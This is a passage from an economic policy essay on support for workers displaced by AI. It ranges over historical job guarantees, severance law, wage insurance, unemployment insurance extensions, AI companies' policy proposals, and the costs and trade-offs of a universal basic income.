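New York's fund still exists, and Siviq's *Nysa-Ila Gai Fund* notes that it also paid emergency benefits during the Covid pandemic. The ILA has since put more effort into limiting the machines. The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) announced that nearly 99% of voting members approved a contract in February 2025 with protections against automation until September 2030.

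The city's newspaper printers made a similar trade in 1974. The *Daily News* and the *New York Times* gave lifetime job guarantees to all 1,800 of their regular and substitute printers, and in return the union let the papers automate as they liked. Freeman describes the composing rooms a few years later as "ghost towns." Elevator operators did worse. Passenger-operated elevators reduced the number of operators from over 24,000 to about 11,000 between 1950 and 1970. Their union won severance pay, pensions and retraining for some of them but could not save the jobs.

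### The carmakers' Jobs Bank

By 1984 the UAW feared that robots would cause mass layoffs. According to Assembly Magazine's *Breaking the Bank*, the union agreed to let GM, Ford and Chrysler install more robots in exchange for what became known as the Jobs Bank, which kept displaced workers on the payroll until the company found them another job.

A laid-off worker spent up to 48 weeks on unemployment insurance and the company's supplement, then entered the Jobs Bank. Workers there could stay home on 85% of base pay, which averaged almost $62,000 a year, or report to the plant or union hall for full base pay, according to The Vindicator's *After two decades, jobs bank on notice*. Some did odd jobs or community service, and others passed the time. They kept their benefits, and some could turn down up to three jobs at other factories before the company cut them off. Milne-Tyte's *GM ends its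 jobs bank program* (2009) reports that the plan covered jobs lost for any reason except falling car sales.

The carmakers had expected to grow and bring these workers back, but they mostly shrank. In the mid-2000s, GM's Jobs Bank had 5,000 to 6,000 people in it and cost up to $800 million a year, according to figures reported by Assembly Magazine, with about 2,500 more people at Chrysler and 1,100 at Ford. If the GM figures are right, each person cost the company as much as $130,000 to $160,000 a year.

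In December 2008 the federal government made ending the Jobs Bank a condition of $17.4 billion in rescue loans to GM and Chrysler. GM closed it on February 2, 2009. The last 1,600 people moved to unemployment insurance and the company supplement, which together came to about 72% of normal weekly pay, according to Workforce's *UAW Agrees to Drop Jobs Bank at General Motors* (2009). The union had won the supplement in 1955, and it was less generous than the Jobs Bank.

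### Why some guarantees held

In all these cases the union had bargaining power, because employers needed its consent to change the work and a strike could close a whole coast or an entire company. It was also clear who owed the money and to whom. The docks had a register of eligible workers and an association that collected from every employer, so a man who worked for a dozen firms in a year still had one guarantee. The machines also saved enough money to pay for the guarantees, and on the docks growing trade and steady retirements kept the cost down. Nothing similar held down the cost of the Jobs Bank, because the other jobs it depended on never appeared.

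Few workers exposed to AI are in this position. Only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union, and software developers and call-center staff rarely have work rules that an employer must buy out. Employers may also not keep the savings from automation, which would leave them little to share with the workers they replace. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competing firms that all automate, lose the spending of the workers they dismiss, and end up with lower profits than if they had all held back.

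Critics say that employer guarantees last only as long as the firm. That was true of the Jobs Bank, and the carmakers' supplement funds failed in the 1970s for much the same reason. The dock guarantees came from a whole industry, so individual firms could fail without ending them. They also survived the port's shift to New Jersey, whose share of hirings rose from 18% in 1958 to 78% in 1989, because employers on both sides of the harbor paid into the same fund. But cargo has to land somewhere near its buyers, while a company that sells software or customer support can move to a place with no levy.

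The critics also say that guarantees cover only people who already have the jobs, and every case supports them on this point. The West Coast union openly defended excluding later hires from the 1960 guarantee, arguing that those workers had given nothing up. Freeman calls the security of New York's printers and longshoremen "a magnificent accomplishment" but concludes that the unions mostly failed to protect jobs for later generations. This did less harm at the time than it might have, because New York gained 321,500 jobs between 1955 and 1969 and its unemployment rate fell to 3.1%. Young people who could not work on the docks could usually work elsewhere. Such guarantees would also exclude the young workers whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, who can't count on a job market that strong.

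### What the law requires now

Without a guarantee, displaced workers can look to their employer only for severance pay, which no general federal law requires. Employers that offer it usually ask workers to sign away the right to sue. In some states, the payment also delays unemployment benefits.

The main duty under U.S. federal law is to give notice. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 applies to employers with at least 100 full-time workers. They must give 60 days' written notice before closing a site where 50 or more people will lose their jobs. They must also give it before laying off at least 500 people at one site, or 50 to 499 people if they make up at least a third of its workforce. An employer that gives no notice owes each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits, which is about $10,000 in wages for someone earning $60,000 a year. Many companies dismiss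 people immediately and pay them for the 60 days instead. Because the thresholds apply to each site separately, a firm that replaces 40 people in each of five offices may owe them neither notice nor pay under the Act.

Some states require more. New York requires 90 days' notice, and since 2023 New Jersey has made large employers that carry out mass layoffs pay each laid-off worker a week's wages per year of service.

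Many other countries require severance by law. In Spain, a worker dismissed for technical or organizational reasons gets 20 days' pay per year of service, up to a year's pay. Someone on $60,000 with four years' service would get about $13,000. In Britain, a 35-year-old with four years' service gets only four weeks' pay, and the law caps the weekly amount. But the British state pays if the employer is insolvent. China requires a month's pay per year of service, within limits, and twice that for an unlawful dismissal. In December 2025 Beijing's labor authorities publicized a case in which arbitrators ruled that replacing a worker with AI did not in itself justify dismissal.

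### Severance in the 2026 layoffs

In the United States, companies mostly decide what workers replaced by AI receive. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, cut about 1,100 jobs in May and said its own use of AI had changed how it worked. Oracle and Meta made large cuts while spending heavily on AI data centers, so they may have been saving money rather than replacing people with AI. The terms below come from the companies' messages to staff, except Oracle's, which come from press reports. The last column shows what a US worker earning $60,000 with four years' service would receive.

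| Company | Severance pay | Health cover | Pay for the example worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 20 weeks, plus 1 per year of service | 6 months | 24 weeks, $27,700 |
| Oracle | 4 weeks for the first year, plus 1 per further year, up to 26 | 1 month | 7 weeks, $8,100 |
| Meta | 16 weeks, plus 2 per year of service | 18 months | 24 weeks, $27,700 |
| Cloudflare | Base pay to the end of 2026 | To the end of 2026 | About 34 weeks, $39,200 |

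Health cover matters as much as pay. For the family whose earner lost a job on June 30, COBRA costs $2,406 a month, so six months of free cover is worth about $14,400 and 18 months about $43,300. Under Oracle's terms, the family would run out of severance in mid-August and would be paying for insurance by then. Under Block's terms, severance and free cover would both last until about the end of the year. These are large technology companies with well-paid staff, and smaller firms in other industries may offer nothing.

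If a law required severance only for workers replaced by AI, employers would have a strong reason to give some other cause for layoffs. At the moment they often have the opposite incentive, because investors like to hear that AI is behind a cut. Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* calls the result "AI washing". Epic Games, however, specifically said that AI was not behind its cut of more than 1,000 jobs. The West Coast agreement of 1960 had the same problem as such a severance law would, because it paid only for hours lost to new methods, but the union and the employers could take disputes to an arbitrator.

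### Severance and the search for work

Severance gives people time to look for a good job, but it may also make them slower to take one. The best-known test is *Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior* (2007), by David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber. It studies Austria during a period when the law gave dismissed workers two months' pay if they had been with the firm for three years and nothing otherwise. Someone dismissed after 35 months is much like someone dismissed after 37, so a sudden difference between the two groups is probably due to the payment. The comparison would be unreliable if firms rushed to dismiss people just before the three-year mark, but the researchers found no sign of this.

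In records of more than half a million job losses, the payment lowered the rate at which people found work by 8 to 12%. An equal drop in the United States would have cut the monthly rate of the 2010s from about 22% to about 20% and lengthened the average search by roughly two weeks. In the same records, ten extra weeks of unemployment insurance lowered the rate by 5 to 9% in the first 20 weeks.

Austrian workers kept their severance pay after finding a job, so it did not reward them for staying unemployed. The payment lengthened their job searches, probably because many people have too little saved to search for as long as they would like. But the longer searches did little or nothing to improve their pay or how long their new jobs lasted. Severance made unemployment easier to bear but did not undo the lasting pay cut that often follows it.

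*Cash-on-Hand and the Duration of Job Search* (2014), by Christoph Basten, Andreas Fagereng and Kjetil Telle, found a larger effect in Norway. It compared workers dismissed just before and just after turning 50, the age at which a collective agreement entitled them to a lump sum. A payment of about 1.2 months' earnings lowered the share back in work after a year by six percentage points. Older workers may have more trouble finding a job, or more reason to give up looking, so this result may not apply to younger workers. Neither study provides much evidence about workers like the Brooklyn longshoremen, who could expect money every year until they retired.

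## Support that follows the worker from job to job

The guarantees on the docks and in the car plants tied workers to one industry or company. Other arrangements stay with workers when they change jobs. Employers fund some and taxpayers fund others, and each has a condition that a universal basic income would not have, such as a recent dismissal or a lower-paid new job. The table gives one scheme of each kind.

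| Arrangement | Who pays | Who qualifies | How much | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable account (Australia's retirement system) | Employers | Nearly all employees | 12% of pay, into the worker's account | Deposits end with the job; the balance stays |
| Job-security council (Sweden) | Employers, about 0.3% of payroll | Workers whom member firms make redundant | A personal adviser, sometimes extra income | Varies by council |
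| Wage insurance (US, 2009–2022) | Federal government | People aged 50 or over who lost a job to foreign trade and earn up to $50,000 in the new one | Half the pay gap, up to $10,000 in total | Up to 2 years |
| Unemployment insurance (US) | Employers, through payroll taxes | Dismissed employees with recent earnings | $471 a week on average | 12 to 26 weeks in most states |
| Retention credit (US, 2020–2021) | Federal government | Employers that kept staff during the pandemic | Up to $26,000 per worker, paid to the employer | Less than 2 years |

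### Accounts that belong to the worker

With portable accounts, each employer contributes a share of the worker's wages to an account that the worker keeps when the job ends. Australia has run its main retirement saving this way since 1992. An employer there contributes $7,200 a year for someone earning $60,000 and cannot take any of it back. An American worker on the same salary who leaves after four years can lose $3,840 of the employer's contributions under vesting rules.

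Deposits stop when wages stop, so an account preserves the benefits a worker has already earned but does not replace lost income. Australians generally cannot withdraw retirement savings before 60, although people who have been on public income support for 26 weeks can apply for a limited sum. Looser withdrawal rules would help workers more after a dismissal but leave them less for old age.

For people without an employer, the deposits may be too small to help much. In 2024 the delivery company DoorDash began testing accounts for its drivers in Pennsylvania, depositing 4% of their earnings before tips. A driver who earned $20,000 before tips would get $800, slightly less than the average monthly premium for single health coverage. Health insurance is also harder to carry from job to job than savings, because money in an account can pay a premium but does not pool risks as an employer plan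 does.

### Sweden's job-security councils

Swedish unions and employers' associations jointly run job-security councils under their collective agreements. The first, for salaried staff, opened in 1974, and one for manual workers followed in 2004. Member firms pay every year whether or not they dismiss anyone. At 0.3% of payroll, a firm pays $180 a year for a worker earning $60,000. The council gives each redundant worker an adviser who helps with applications, training or starting a business, often before the job ends. Some councils also top up the unemployment benefits of older staff with long service. Since 2022 the state has also offered grants and loans to experienced workers who go back to study. These are worth up to about 80% of pay, subject to a ceiling, for up to 44 weeks.

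Because thousands of firms pay into the councils in advance, a worker's support does not depend on whether the firm that dismissed them is still solvent. The carmakers' Jobs Bank had no such protection. But temporary and recently hired staff often do not qualify for the councils' support. Laid-off workers in Sweden find work quickly by international standards, though it is hard to tell how much the councils contribute to this, because they offer help to nearly everyone covered, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

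Collective agreements cover about nine in ten Swedish workers, whereas few Americans belong to a union. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that the US government authorize unions to run jobless benefits and retraining, which would give non-members a reason to deal with a union.

### Wage insurance

If a worker earned w₀ before losing a job and earns w in the new one, wage insurance raises their income to w + φ(w₀ − w), where φ is the share of the gap it covers. In the American scheme φ was one half, so someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year. Payments could last up to two years, counted from when the worker found a job or used up their unemployment benefits, whichever came first. Workers still searching when their benefits ran out therefore received payments for less than two years.

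If the earner in the $60,000 household took a job at $45,000, the scheme would pay half the gap, or $7,500 a year, until the payments reached the $10,000 cap after 16 months. At $51,000 the worker would get nothing, because the new wage was over the limit. Workers under 50 were not eligible at any wage.

In theory, the payment makes people search harder and accept lower offers, since every offer below the old wage is worth more to them. Critics worry that people might settle for poor jobs and still be in them when the payments stop.

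The best evidence comes from Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, who linked Census Bureau employment records to the program's files. They followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared people who were slightly over 50 when they lost their jobs with people slightly under. The two groups should otherwise have had similar prospects, but disability benefits are also easier to get from age 50, which might lead some of the older group to stop working. To account for this, they measured the gap between the same two age groups among workers whose firms had applied to the program and been refused, and subtracted it from the first.

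Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, and the effect faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, workers just under the age limit earned $68,630, and eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner. There was no sign of lower wages or worse jobs. One likely reason is that employers make poorer offers to people who have been out of work for a long time, so searching for less time made up for being less selective. The government's savings on unemployment benefits and its added tax revenue together exceeded the cost of the payments.

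The study's comparison group, workers under 50, could draw extended unemployment benefits if they joined a training course. This may have kept some of them out of work longer and made wage insurance look better, but the researchers' simulations suggest that it does not explain the result. The effect of making everyone eligible is more uncertain. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims qualified, so employers had no reason to respond. In *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, the same researchers acknowledge that employers might offer lower wages under a larger scheme, knowing that the state would make up part of the difference.

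Two foreign schemes had much less effect. Canada's Earnings Supplement Project offered a random sample of displaced workers in five cities 75% of the gap between their old and new earnings for two years, with modest measured effects. Participants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many could not. Germany paid workers aged 50 or over half the gap in the first year and 30% in the second, but they had to apply before starting the new job. When researchers told some eligible Germans about the scheme, awareness rose but few more people used it, and the estimates of its effect on employment were too imprecise to draw conclusions from.

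Both schemes had rules that kept people out. The early American version, which also had a 26-week deadline, attracted few workers too. Hyman and colleagues point to another Canadian program, which paid half the gap between earnings and a fixed benchmark. It raised employment and earnings by similar amounts and also paid for itself. The failures are therefore better evidence against deadlines and paperwork than against the basic idea. Still, one good study of Americans near 50 is weak support for a national program, and there is no comparable evidence for a 30-year-old programmer.

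Even at its best, wage insurance covers a small part of what workers lose. Davis and von Wachter estimated a lifetime loss of $84,000 on a $60,000 salary when unemployment was low, more than eight times the American cap on payments. Wage insurance pays nothing to people who find no job.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance and the problem of proof

The American wage insurance scheme was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which ran from 1962 to 2022 for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. TAA also paid for retraining and, at its most generous, extended unemployment benefits for up to three years. It is the closest American precedent for a program aimed at people displaced by AI, but it reached few of the workers it was meant for.

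Workers, or someone acting for them, had to ask the government to certify that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in the program's first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million people between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate dropped from 81% in 1980 to under 15% in 1981 and 1982, though trade had not become much less disruptive in a year. The program expanded again in 2009, when it first covered service workers, and lapsed in 2022 because Congress did not renew it.

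The cause of a layoff is often unclear even to the firm. A factory that faces cheap imports may buy robots to compete, then lay off the people whose work the robots do. According to Hyman and colleagues, investigators could demand confidential company records but still had to use considerable judgment to separate the effects of trade from those of technology. AI would make the problem worse, because a firm can cut staff when sales are weak and leave the remaining workers to fill the gap with AI tools. Employers who wanted to help their workers or impress investors could also name AI as the cause.

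Evaluators disagree about how much TAA helped the people it reached. Several early studies found that it did little to reduce their losses. The largest, published by Mathematica in 2012, found that after four years recipients had almost caught up with other unemployed workers in employment and earnings. Such comparisons are difficult because recipients often came from declining industries. A 2018 study by Benjamin Hyman addressed this problem by using differences in how often investigators approved petitions. Workers whose case happened to go to a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over ten years. If that is right, the training worked better than its reputation suggests, and the program's main failure was that so few people received it.

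Some economists now want a version of TAA for workers displaced by AI. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for Automation Adjustment Assistance, which would start at about $700 million a year and grow if displacement grew. In 2021 TAA spent $441 million on 21,286 participants, or about $20,700 each. At that cost per person, $700 million would cover about 34,000 people, equal to less than a quarter of the job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026.

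The alternative is to help workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. Will Raderman of the Searchlight Institute and Alex Mechanick of the Niskanen Center argue for expanding unemployment and re-employment programs for all workers, according to Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*. This would cost more per year because it would help more people, but workers would not have to prove that automation caused their job loss. Some conservatives reject both approaches. Solon and Gramm argue that earlier programs did little for the workers they were meant to help and raised costs for everyone else.

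### Longer unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance already pays most displaced workers regardless of why their employer no longer needs them, so it is the easiest program to extend. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and three other Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits would last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. All states would have to meet minimum standards, and a new jobseeker's allowance would cover people who do not qualify for unemployment insurance, such as gig workers. People displaced by technological change could get up to 26 more weeks of "Transition Wages" while they retrained, but this would again raise the problem of proving that technology caused the job loss.

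The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. An earlier version, from 2025, gives an idea of the amounts. It would have required every state to offer 26 weeks of benefits worth 75% of wages, and would have given workers not covered by unemployment insurance $250 a week, according to the Office of Senator Bennet. Without a cap, the $60,000 earner would receive $865 a week, or $22,500 over 26 weeks. Alabama currently pays at most $3,850 for the same job loss. The freelance translator, who gets no unemployment insurance today, would receive about $1,080 a month.

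Of the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues modeled, only the extreme scenario reaches the 8.5% trigger by 2030. In the other two, a clerk who needs a year to find work would still depend on the regular weeks of benefits.

The usual objection to longer benefits is that they discourage people from looking for work, and the Austrian records did show a modest effect of this kind. But Anthropic cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic which found that extensions did little to discourage searching and helped families keep up essential spending. These results are compatible because, when there are few vacancies, a person who searches less mostly leaves a job for someone else, so total employment barely changes.

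Extending unemployment benefits doesn't help people who never receive them, and getting people to claim may be harder than deciding how long to pay them. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that benefit claims in 2026 did not rise along with unemployment.

### Paying firms to keep staff

A retention credit cuts the taxes of an employer that keeps workers it might otherwise dismiss. Anthropic proposes a credit lasting several years for companies that adopt AI and move affected staff into substantially different roles. The worker keeps a wage and health plan throughout, which no other arrangement in the table can offer.

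The state cannot easily tell which workers a firm would have kept without a retention credit, so it spends some of the money on jobs the firm would not have cut. Such credits can also prop up unproductive firms. The pandemic's Employee Retention Credit attracted so many dubious claims that the IRS stopped processing new ones in September 2023. A condition about "different roles" would be just as easy to abuse, because a company can quickly change a job title.

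A more modest idea is to remove the tax code's bias toward spending on AI over training. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, points out that a business can deduct the cost of an AI system at once but faces restrictions on deducting training, and that tax-free educational assistance is limited to $5,250 a year per worker. Lifting those limits would make retraining cheaper relative to a layoff, but would probably change an employer's decision only when the two options already cost about the same.

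### OpenAI's proposals and the people they miss

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) presents policy ideas that the company calls "early and exploratory." The most distinctive of its several ideas about work is "efficiency dividends", under which a company whose costs fall because of AI would spend some of the savings on its workers' benefits. CFO Dive lists larger retirement contributions, a bigger employer share of health costs, and subsidies for child care and elder care. OpenAI also wants employers and unions to test a 32-hour week at full pay and make it permanent if output does not fall.

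Dismissed workers get none of these benefits. Suppose AI lets a firm of 100 people do the same work with 80, and the firm dismisses 20 and spends part of the savings on a better health plan. The 80 who remain are better off, but the 20 whose dismissal produced the savings lose their health plan. Employers' contributions would also go mainly to workers who already have good benefits.

The shorter week, by contrast, could prevent some dismissals. The same firm could keep all 100 people on four days a week and get the same output. But its wage bill would not fall, so its owners would gain much less from the technology. The firm would find that hard to sustain if its rivals each dismissed 20 workers.

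OpenAI's other proposals do more for people who have lost their jobs. The company proposes benefit accounts "attached to the individual, not the job", into which several sources could pay. The 20 could keep what they had already built up, and if the state were one of the sources, deposits could continue while they had no wage. Even Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, a critique in the libertarian magazine Reason, supports this part, because tying insurance to an employer makes people reluctant to change jobs.

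OpenAI also proposes extra support that would start automatically when measures of disruption passed set thresholds and end when conditions settled. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, this would include more flexible unemployment benefits, quick cash payments and training vouchers. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* adds wage insurance, but gives no thresholds or amounts. It is therefore unclear whether the 20 people would get any of this support if they lost their jobs in a good year. With unemployment at 4.0%, a national trigger would probably not have started the support in November 2026. Triggers for particular industries would catch such cases sooner, but Searchlight Institute objects that they would bring back the narrow eligibility rules that hampered TAA.

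### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's June 2026 framework is more specific about timing, using the unemployment rate as the main signal for when to introduce each set of measures.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all, wage insurance, retention credits, training grants, easier occupational licensing |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance with automatic and uniform triggers, help for hard-hit industries, monthly relief payments |
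| Above historical peaks | Benefits that move towards a common floor, larger wage insurance, public jobs in care and teaching, new taxes, possibly a UBI or public wealth fund |

The investment accounts would extend the federal accounts that already exist for children, starting with young adults and people in exposed occupations. Owners could spend the money on retraining or moving. Anthropic says the accounts grow too slowly to help anyone displaced soon. The monthly relief payments at 10% matter more for the new graduates whom employers are not hiring, because people entering the labor market could qualify without an earnings record after a documented job search. People who had used up their unemployment benefits would also receive the payments.

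The unemployment rate is a simple signal, but it can miss other harm to workers. If wages adjusted at once in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, cognitive workers would take a large pay cut but few would be unemployed, so a rule based on unemployment alone would not help them. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and suggests also watching wages, labor force participation and labor's share of national income, but doesn't say how far any of these would have to move. Even the standard extreme scenario, with 11.9% unemployment, would fall in the second tier. The highest monthly rate since the Second World War was 14.8%, in April 2020.

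In the top tier, Anthropic would stop linking benefits to past wages, and it argues that payments should converge on one level for everybody as extensions get longer. The usual case for a replacement rate is that it protects people from a sudden drop in income while they look for a similar job. A person with a $130,000 salary has a bigger mortgage than one with a $60,000 salary, and both need a few months to adjust. At a replacement rate of 50%, they would get about $5,400 and $2,500 a month. After three years without work, this argument is weaker, since both have had time to change how they live. They may never earn their old wages again, and taxpayers who earn less than the higher benefit, $65,000 a year, would be helping to pay for it.

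Low caps already have some of this effect. In Alabama, anyone who earned more than about $28,600 a year gets the same $275 a week. The stingiest systems therefore have a common floor. How generous a floor is depends on its level, and Anthropic does not propose a level.

A common floor also brings unemployment insurance much closer to a guaranteed income. Once everyone out of work gets the same amount with no time limit, the main remaining differences are that recipients must look for work and lose the payment when they take a job. Anthropic describes the floor as an "on-ramp" to other forms of redistribution, which could include a UBI.

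This is also why it warns that measures from the earlier tiers, which suit a temporary shock, could entrench the link between income and employment. That link might need loosening if demand for human work stayed low. Wage insurance and retention credits, for example, pay only for people who have jobs. Once such a benefit exists, the people and firms who receive it have a reason to defend it. American health insurance is still tied to jobs more than 80 years after a wartime wage rule encouraged employers to offer it.

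Anthropic expects to phase out some of the early measures if conditions get that bad, but its top tier still includes wage insurance, with higher caps and longer payments. Wage insurance may help people who can find some work at much lower pay. It would do nothing for those who can't find any, and a government that spent heavily on it might have less left for them. In a milder downturn, the risk is loosening the link too early and giving up a measure with good evidence behind it. Both risks are hard to avoid because nobody will know at the time whether a rise in unemployment is temporary.

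Both companies sell the technology whose effects they are planning for. Anthropic has committed $200 million to research that would include trials of such policies (Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*). Independent trials would be valuable because very little is known about how well social insurance works for people displaced by AI, according to the California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work*.

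### Edwards's case for rebuilding unemployment insurance

Kathryn Anne Edwards wants to improve ordinary jobs, and she favors a better unemployment system over a universal basic income (UBI). She thinks supporting a UBI means accepting that AI will put millions out of work and that nothing can be done about it. She calls a UBI "deeply conservative and profoundly inadequate" (Edwards).

In another column, Edwards (2026) proposes a plan for long-term unemployment, for which the United States has no program. People would first go through a short-term program that offers counseling and requires them to look for work. Anyone still out of work would then meet a counselor and choose a form of support. The government might pay for training, a move to a place with more jobs, or the start of a small business. It might also offer a public job, for example in an expanded AmeriCorps, the federal service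 program.

Edwards sees health insurance as the main obstacle, and proposes enrolling people in Medicaid when they apply for unemployment benefits. The $60,000 household would then no longer have to choose between a $2,406 monthly COBRA premium and a marketplace plan. The single software developer, whose income is just over the Medicaid limit, would benefit even more. Edwards overstates the problem when she says applicants must first spend their savings, since eligibility for most adults under 65 depends on income, not savings. But Medicaid's new work rules, which fall hardest on people with long job searches, strengthen her case.

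A UBI of $1,000 a month would not cover that COBRA premium or find anyone a job, but it would reach people without an application, a counselor or a decision about whether they had searched hard enough. Edwards's program would need many counselors. About 2 million Americans had been unemployed for 27 weeks or more in October 2026, when the overall unemployment rate was low, and a serious shock could multiply that number within a year or two. State offices that took months to extend benefits in the pandemic would have to help each of these people individually.

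Edwards's plan also assumes that workers have jobs to move to. She concedes that training does not create jobs, but most unemployed people find work fairly quickly, so the assumption is reasonable for now. If demand for human work fell permanently, moving grants and courses would mostly change who got the remaining jobs, and public employment would have to provide nearly all of her program's support.

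## What a basic income would pay, who would gain and where the money would come from

The best-known American proposal for a UBI is $1,000 a month for every adult. Andrew Yang campaigned on it as an answer to automation in his run for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. The country has about 270 million adults, so the gross cost would be about $3.2 trillion a year, a tenth of GDP and roughly three-fifths of federal tax revenue. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, calculated that paying the same sum to every American, including children, would have used up almost all federal revenue at the time. Revenue has grown since, so the share would now be nearer three-quarters.

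### Gross and net cost

The net cost is much smaller, because most people would pay back some or all of the money. Suppose the government funds the payment with an additional 20% tax on all income. Someone with a yearly income of E receives $12,000 and pays 0.2E. The two amounts are equal at an income of $60,000, so people with lower incomes gain and people with higher incomes lose.

In an invented example, ten adults have incomes of zero, $10,000, $15,000, $25,000, $35,000, $45,000, $60,000, $80,000, $110,000 and $220,000, a spread roughly similar to that of American incomes. The average is $60,000, so the levy raises $120,000, exactly enough for ten payments. The six people with the lowest incomes gain $46,000 between them, the seventh breaks even, and the top three pay the $46,000. Only 38% of the gross cost therefore moves from one person to another. On a national scale that would be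 about $1.2 trillion a year, or 4% of GDP, less than the cost of Social Security.

Supporters of a UBI tend to quote the net cost and opponents the gross cost. The net cost measures how much spending power is transferred between people. The gross cost determines the tax rate, which applies to every extra dollar anyone earns. A worker in the 12% income tax bracket now keeps about 80 cents of an extra dollar after payroll tax, and would keep about 60 cents with the levy. The figures here assume that nobody works less as a result, an assumption that trials of unconditional cash can only partly test.

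### Three people before and after automation

The table shows what the payment and the levy would do for three people. It leaves out all other taxes and benefits.

| | Worker on $40,000 | Worker on $80,000 | Graduate never hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income while working, no UBI | $40,000 | $80,000 | – |
| Income while working, with UBI and levy | $44,000 | $76,000 | – |
| Income without a job, no UBI | $0 | $0 | $0 |
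| Income without a job, with UBI | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Replacement rate | 30% | 15% | – |

The graduate gains most, because the $12,000 may be the only income they have.

A UBI helps the two workers less when they are dismissed than the table suggests, because they were already receiving it. The $80,000 worker's income falls from $76,000 to $12,000. That drop of $64,000 is $16,000 less than the lost earnings because the worker no longer pays the levy. This UBI therefore covers 20 cents of each dollar of lost earnings, the same as the levy rate.

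The same calculation applies to a pay cut. If the $80,000 worker finds a new job at $68,000, the levy falls by $2,400 a year, which is a fifth of the lost pay. American wage insurance would have paid this worker nothing, because the new wage is above its $50,000 limit. The levy keeps adjusting to the worker's pay for the rest of their career. If the lifetime loss is 1.4 years' pay, as Davis and von Wachter estimated for layoffs when unemployment is low, the worker loses $112,000 and pays about $22,000 less in levy. Under its final rules, wage insurance paid at most $10,000 in total.

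### Against unemployment insurance, severance and the price of a health plan

Unemployment insurance and severance pay much more than a UBI at first and then stop. For the worker on $80,000:

| | Per month | Share of former pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | $1,000 | 15% | $12,000 a year, with no end |
| Unemployment insurance, national average | $2,041 | 31% | $7,300 over 15.5 weeks |
| Unemployment insurance, New York | $3,333 | 50% | $20,000 over 26 weeks |
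| Unemployment insurance, Alabama | $1,192 | 18% | $3,850 over 14 weeks |
| 20 weeks' severance | $6,667 | 100% | $30,800 |

Total UBI payments would overtake Alabama's benefits in the fourth month and New York's after 20 months, and would match the severance pay after about 31 months. If workers found jobs at the rate of the 2010s, fewer than one in 2,000 would still be looking by then, though in practice more would be. Severance is therefore worth far more to a worker who finds a similar job within a year, while the UBI is worth more to someone who never gets back to their old pay.

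Congress could add a UBI and keep unemployment insurance, and employers could still offer severance. People would lose some other support if Congress paid for the UBI by cutting other programs, or if employers decided that their workers no longer needed severance.

COBRA health insurance for a family costs $2,406 a month, so one adult's $1,000 payment would cover about 42% of it. A couple's two payments would still fall $406 short, leaving nothing for food or rent. A single worker would have $167 left after paying $833 for individual cover.

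A UBI could make some families ineligible for free insurance through Medicaid. Eligibility depends on taxable income, and Alaska's yearly dividend to its residents is taxable. If Congress treated a UBI the same way, the couple with two children who live on one $60,000 salary would have $2,000 a month from the UBI and $2,041 a month in unemployment benefits after the layoff. The total of $4,041 is above the family's Medicaid limit of about $3,800. They would qualify again once the unemployment benefits ended. Congress could avoid this by exempting the payment, but it would have to do so for every program with an income limit.

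### Who gains too much and who loses

The most common objection to a UBI is that it gives money to people who don't need it. In the example, the person on $220,000 receives $12,000 but pays $44,000 in tax. Under a negative income tax, that person would receive nothing and pay $32,000, which is the same net amount, but people who lost their jobs would get help later. The objection is stronger if the tax that funds the UBI does not reach the rich, because they would then keep the payment.

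Replacing existing programs with a UBI is much riskier for the poorest people. A single parent with two children who earns $20,000 a year can get about $7,300 from the earned income tax credit and roughly $5,000 in food assistance. If Congress abolished both to pay for a UBI that goes only to adults, the parent would receive $12,000, pay a $4,000 levy and end up more than $4,000 a year worse off. If the existing programs stayed, the parent would be $8,000 better off, but the government would have to raise the full cost of the UBI through new taxes.

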